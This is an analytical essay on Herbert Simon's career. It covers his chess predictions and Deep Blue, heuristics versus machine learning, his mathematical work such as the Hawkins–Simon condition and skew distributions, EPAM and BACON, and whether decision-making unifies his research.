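In a 1957 address to the Operations Research Society of America, published the next year with Newell as co-author, Simon said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to use such words about machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", but did not supply the definitions Bellman wanted. Both predictions missed their deadline. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. The prediction about psychology has come true only loosely. Psychologists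 widely adopted the idea of thinking as computation after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, but psychological theories still don't usually take the form of programs.

Deep Blue won by a method that Simon had not expected. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way" and that it played through "sheer speed of calculation". According to Gobet, Simon played down the delay and was pleased that a computer had won, but he was disappointed that it had relied on brute force instead of heuristic search.

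Simon had expected programmers to make machines good at chess by teaching them the heuristics of human experts, and Deep Blue's victory showed that he was wrong. But it is no evidence against his claim that people, who cannot calculate at anything like Deep Blue's speed, play well by searching selectively. Simon had drawn this distinction in his autobiography, before the match, in response to critics who called the Logic Theorist primitive beside newer theorem-provers. He wrote that he and Newell "were interested in simulating human problem solving".

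Faster hardware greatly widens the bounds on a computer's rationality, but brute force did not remove them or turn the computer into Rational Economic Man. Simon had estimated that eight moves by each side allow 10²⁴ lines of play. A machine that examined a billion lines every second would need more than thirty million years to get through them. Any chess computer therefore has to stop somewhere and rely on an estimate of how good a position is.

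### Heuristics and machine learning

Later programs moved further from Simon's plan of using human experts as teachers. Google's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing millions of games against itself. Gigerenzer and Goldstein class it with Deep Blue as a triumph of computing power. That fits its training, but AlphaZero chooses moves by using what it has learned to concentrate on promising lines. In this respect its play is closer to heuristic search than Deep Blue's was, though it learned its heuristics without human teachers.

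Gigerenzer and Goldstein concede that machine learning has beaten Simon's approach in chess and several other areas. They argue that human heuristics can still compete on ill-structured problems, where the possible events are not all known and the rules may change. In chess, by contrast, nothing outside the rules can happen. Their best example is Google Flu Trends, which used 50 million search terms to forecast visits to the doctor for flu. A rule that used a single recent data point was substantially more accurate. They also report that short decision trees modelled on expert judgement are much easier to understand than random forests, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and can perform as well.

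Another of their examples looks weaker now. They praise a checklist by the historian Allan Lichtman, which counts reasons for and against the candidates, for correctly predicting Donald Trump's victory in 2016. In 2024 Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost. The flu and decision-tree results are stronger, but they compare simple rules with specialised forecasting methods, so they don't show how such rules would compare with the general-purpose models of 2026, which learn from a far wider range of material.

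Simon might not have accepted this way of rescuing his programme. In a 1973 paper he argued that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that AI would need no new kind of process to solve ill-structured ones. He denied that even chess was well-structured in practice, since no player can work through all its possibilities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think he was mistaken, and acknowledge that they never had the chance to discuss it with him.

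## Whether one preoccupation accounts for the work

Simon's progression from studying Milwaukee's playgrounds to working on the Logic Theorist is the best evidence for the claim that one preoccupation, decision-making, accounts for his work across his fields. But this evidence is selective because it omits much of his mathematics. The claim requires that his main contributions concern decisions, that "decision-making" mean the same thing in all of them, and that this interest, rather than chance or new equipment, moved him from one field to the next.

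### Mathematics without a chooser

Feigenbaum wrote that decision-making unified "most" of Simon's contributions, and Simon wrote that "almost everything" he had done fell within his narrow strip, so a few unrelated papers would not contradict either claim. But the exceptions include well-known theorems, and Simon himself distinguished them from his work on decision-making. In his 1978 autobiographical note for the Nobel organisation, he discussed several of them, then explained that he had said less about decision-making than about "my other research in economics" because his Nobel lecture covered decision-making.

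Simon's paper furthest from decision-making is about physics, and nobody in its theory makes a choice. Published in 1947, it sets out axioms for Newtonian mechanics, a short list of assumptions from which the rest of the theory follows. Mass is hard to define because nobody observes it directly. The physicist Ernst Mach had suggested comparing masses by their motion: if two bodies act only on each other and one accelerates three times as much, it has a third of the mass. Simon built on this idea so that an observer could work out masses from recorded movements. He called his lifelong interest in the philosophy of physics an "unexpected by-product" of the graduate physics he had studied to strengthen his mathematics and learn what a "hard" science was like.

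The Hawkins–Simon condition, which he worked out with the philosopher David Hawkins, concerns whether an economy can produce more than it uses up. Suppose a ton of steel takes two tons of coal to make, and a ton of coal takes 0.4 tons of steel for rails and machinery. Each ton of steel then uses up 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 tons of steel, which leaves a fifth of the output for customers. If a ton of coal took 0.6 tons of steel instead, each ton of steel would use up 1.2 tons, and no level of output could supply any customer. For two goods like these, the condition is that the two input figures multiply to less than 1. For any number of goods, the determinants of the successively larger top-left blocks of *I* − *A* must all be positive, where *A* is the table of inputs per unit of output and *I* is the identity matrix. Whether the condition holds does not depend on who decides what to produce or how well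 they decide.

Simon's 1955 model of skew distributions explains why so many things come in a few very large or common cases and many small or rare ones. In the model, each word an author writes in a book has a small fixed chance of being new to the book. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, with a probability proportional to how often that word has already appeared, so common words become more common. When the chance of a new word is close to zero, the share of the vocabulary that appears exactly *i* times settles near 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Half the words appear once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times, while a handful appear constantly. Simon applied the same mathematics to cities, incomes and scientists' publications, and later, with Yuji Ijiri and others, to the sizes of firms. Although a firm's managers make decisions, the model leaves those decisions out and produces realistic firm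 sizes from chance and growth in proportion to size.

Causal ordering is closer to his main subject. It is a way of reading cause and effect from a set of equations. Suppose one equation fixes the rainfall, another gives the wheat harvest from the rainfall, and a third gives the price from the harvest. Anyone solving them has to find the rainfall first, then the harvest, then the price. Simon took the order of solution as the causal order, so rainfall affects the price but not the reverse. He also worked out how this ordering relates to identifiability, the question of whether data can reveal the separate equations. A government that wants to control the price of wheat needs this knowledge to tell which relations will still hold after it intervenes. But research is not a study of decision-making just because somebody might act on it, since that definition would also include astronomy.

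Near-decomposability is a better candidate for an exception. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a building with thin partitions between the cubicles in each room and thicker walls between rooms. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly across the building. Over a short period, one can study each room almost as if the others did not exist. Over a long period, only the average temperature of each room matters to the rest. Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved theorems about when such simplifications are safe. The mathematics does not involve anyone making choices, but Simon drew a conclusion from it about people who do. They have limited minds and can understand a complex system if it divides into parts in this way, but they may be largely unable to understand one that does not.

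So the premise that Simon's contributions concern decisions holds only in its hedged form. His ambition to make the social sciences more rigorous explains the exceptions better. Simon entered university believing that the social sciences needed "the same kind of rigor" as physics, and he intended to become a mathematical social scientist. In 1978 he still named the "hardening" of the social sciences as one of his two guiding principles in the politics of science. The Hawkins–Simon condition and the skew distributions belong to that programme whether or not they concern decisions.

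### How far the word stretches

Simon had a good reason for moving from decisions to problem solving. In the early 1950s his group at Carnegie was studying how organisations decide, and he recalled that the work made them feel "the need for a more adequate theory of human problem-solving". People cannot choose an option until somebody has found it, and finding it often means solving a problem. Problem solving also fits the three phases of decision-making that he set out in 1960. His models of memory and scientific discovery are harder to fit into those phases.

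Feigenbaum, the student who heard Simon call himself a monomaniac about decision-making, wrote a program that memorised nonsense syllables as his doctoral project under Simon's supervision. The program, EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), sorts syllables through a branching set of tests. If it has learned only DAX and JIR, a test of the first letter tells them apart. That test can't separate DUK from DAX, so when DUK arrives, the program adds a test of another letter. EPAM can also forget a syllable that is still in its memory. After it has learned more syllables, a partial cue that used to lead to DAX may lead somewhere else. Psychologists had long known that new learning interferes with people's recall in a similar way.

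A syllable takes one path at each branch, but calling that a decision would mean that a coin-sorting machine makes decisions too. Memory does bear on decisions, though less directly. Gobet (2016), in *From Bounded Rationality to Expertise*, lists limited attention and slow learning among the restrictions that led Simon to reject perfect rationality as a "fantasy", and a model of learning describes one of those restrictions in detail.

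Memory also helps people work around their limits. In experiments that Simon and William Chase reported in 1973, a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could put back about sixteen pieces from memory, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage nearly vanished. Simon concluded that masters recognise many familiar patterns, which bring promising moves to mind before they begin to search.

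BACON, which Simon developed with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow, looks for laws in tables of numbers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe it as searching for invariants, such as constant ratios. It uses rules of thumb to choose what to calculate next. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. If a result stays constant, it reports a law. The table shows these rules applied to three planets, where *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun and *P* is the time it takes to orbit the Sun, both as multiples of the Earth's.

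| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and its orbital period, *P*, rise together, so BACON tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*, which rises as *D*/*P* falls. Multiplying those two terms gives *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. BACON rediscovered Ohm's law in a similar way. But its programmers had already picked out the relevant quantities, which Kepler had to do for himself.

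If proving, memorising and discovering all count as decision-making, the term may cover all thinking, and Simon's remark would not then identify a single preoccupation. The best reply is that many of his models share a specific mechanism, search under limits. There are too many possibilities to examine, so the searcher produces a few candidates, uses fallible rules to pick where to look next, and stops when a candidate meets some standard. Simon's house seller, the Logic Theorist and BACON all work this way. This mechanism excludes reflexes, trying every possibility, and working out an answer from a formula.

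The mechanism even excludes some of Simon's work on decisions. A manager can use the production rule Simon devised with three colleagues to decide how many people to employ next month, but the answer comes from a formula, without any search. BACON searches, but it makes no decision in the everyday sense. Search and decision-making therefore overlap but are not the same subject. The limits are more constant than either, since they explain why the production rule relies on simplified costs and why BACON, which cannot try every formula, needs rules of thumb.

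Even a shared mechanism would not guarantee a coherent picture of the mind. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Functionalism and Inner Complexity*, asks whether Simon's views combine into "a single overarching vision of human cognition", and he finds an apparent inconsistency. Some of the views he lists are in tension. Simon and his colleagues held that one can describe thinking as information processing largely without reference to the material that carries it out. But Simon also traced much intelligent behaviour to simple mechanisms in a complicated environment. In his best-known illustration, which Feigenbaum retold in the obituary, an ant takes an intricate path across a beach because grains of sand are in its way, though the ant itself may be quite simple.

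Later research on the body's role in thinking seems at first to support some of these strands at the expense of others. Rupert argues that where Simon's pronouncements were premature or lopsided, his other views correct them. This defends Simon's psychology, but it doesn't show that one preoccupation accounts for his work, since his views about the mind could all agree without all being about decisions.

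### Drift, opportunity and the computer

Simon wrote in the Nobel note that his career was "settled at least as much by drift as by choice". A term paper led to a research job in city administration, which led to another at Berkeley. When the Berkeley grant ran out in 1942, a friend who was leaving the Illinois Institute of Technology helped him get a post there. Back in Chicago, he regularly attended the seminars of the Cowles Commission, a group of mathematical economists. In a review of Simon's autobiography, also titled *Models of My Life*, Gladwin (1992) adds that Simon had switched from economics to political science as a student to avoid a compulsory accounting course.

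Gladwin also quotes Simon as saying he had made "very few" deliberate, wrenching decisions about his direction, and that "responses to opportunities and circumstances" had put him on his particular roads. Simon counted persuading Dorothea Pye to marry him among his few important decisions, and thought it the best of them.

In the last chapter of his autobiography, in a passage that Gobet quotes, Simon described his life as a heuristic search and said of goals that "they do not so much guide the search as emerge from it". This complicates the claim that one preoccupation accounts for his work. If his goals emerged as he went along, his preoccupation with decision-making may have partly developed from the work it seems to explain.

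The timing helps to separate drift from his interest in decisions. That interest began with the term paper on organisations, before he took the jobs. The Cowles seminars later drew him into mathematical economics, which he worked on mainly between 1950 and 1955, but he wrote that decision-making in organisations remained "my main occupation" during that work. Drift largely determined which colleagues and problems he encountered. His interest in decisions explains how he approached many of them, but not the theorems he proved because the economists around him were proving theorems. His "central research interest" eventually became the computer simulation of human cognition, which he said in 1978 still absorbed him.

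Simon's colleagues Klahr and Kotovsky named a simpler motive: "Following his curiosity was what his life was about." Gobet remembered him learning new languages, working at trifling puzzles, and giving a campus talk called "The cat curiosity couldn't kill". Curiosity explains the physics, which a preoccupation with decision-making cannot, but it would explain a career in another field, such as botany, equally well.

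Gigerenzer and Goldstein offer a more specific rival explanation, the "tools-to-theories heuristic". Scientists who use a tool every day come to treat it as a model of the thing they study, and their colleagues accept the resulting theory once they use the tool too. In one of their examples, psychologists began using statistical tests routinely and then came to describe perception as a kind of statistical test that balances false alarms against misses. Simon's case looks similar. He learned to program and, later the same summer, began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols.

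Simon himself supplied some of the best evidence. Writing about EPAM in 1979, he explained that because computers do one thing at a time, "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". By his own account, he took a central assumption about human learning from the computer. Events at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies also support Gigerenzer and Goldstein, because interest in the mind was not enough there without a computer that people could easily use. The centre's co-founder George Miller held views so close to those of Newell and Simon that they accused him and his co-authors of stealing them, yet the centre was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and 56 of those went on debugging and maintenance.

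Simon answered the argument with "right on!" but complained that it was "a bit too one-sided", since observations lead to discoveries too. "Down with first causes!" he wrote. In his 1994 email he credited both the computer and his years of studying decision-makers, which is reasonable. His interest in decisions helps explain why he was among the first to use a computer this way, and the computer explains much of the theory he then built. BACON, which treats discovery as a search for patterns in data, fits oddly with the origin of Simon's own idea of the mind as a computer, which came largely from a tool.

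### What his interpreters conclude

Gobet, a psychologist who worked with Simon on chess, wrote that Simon's interests "by and large" came down to one question, bounded rationality. "By and large" is a hedge, like Feigenbaum's "most". Gobet's version fits the work better than Simon's remark because it gives the limits on rationality as much weight as the decisions, so it easily covers the chess memory experiments, though it still leaves out the Hawkins–Simon condition.

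Simon's biographer Hunter Crowther-Heyck, who later published as Hunter Heyck, looks for the unity of Simon's work in the kind of system he studied. In *Defining the Computer*, Heyck (2008) writes that Simon saw the computer, the organisation and the individual mind as "species of the genus information processor", and hoped this view would answer "the problems of choice and control in complex systems". In the second part of the article, Heyck adds that Simon thought all three were essentially "both organisms and bureaucracies". This explains better than Gobet's account why Simon, who had studied city government, felt at home with computers. The reference to complex systems also covers near-decomposability, but Heyck's account doesn't cover Simon's work on Newtonian mechanics.

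Frantz and Marsh begin with the Greek poet Archilochus's saying, made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. They find the contrast too "trite" for Simon and call him both. If his work had a "golden thread", they write, it was the development of a better theory of human problem-solving, with computer simulation as a tool. Later in the chapter they describe his lifelong concern as theorising "human behavior, or rationality, or decision-making". That description is so broad that it would be hard to find a paper of Simon's on people that didn't fit it. Calling him both a hedgehog and a fox is hard to refute for much the same reason.

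In another version of the chapter, Frantz and Marsh endorse Dasgupta's view that a mind like Simon's has a distinctive "cognitive style", rather than flitting between subjects or making a patchwork of them. Dasgupta also writes that *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon's book on man-made things and their design, "in a sense unifies" his contributions, and Feigenbaum recommended the same book to anyone who wanted the essential Simon in one volume. A style of thinking can extend to any subject, including the axioms of mechanics, which Gobet's and Heyck's accounts leave out. But Simon had described his preoccupation to Feigenbaum as a subject, decision-making, rather than a style of thinking.
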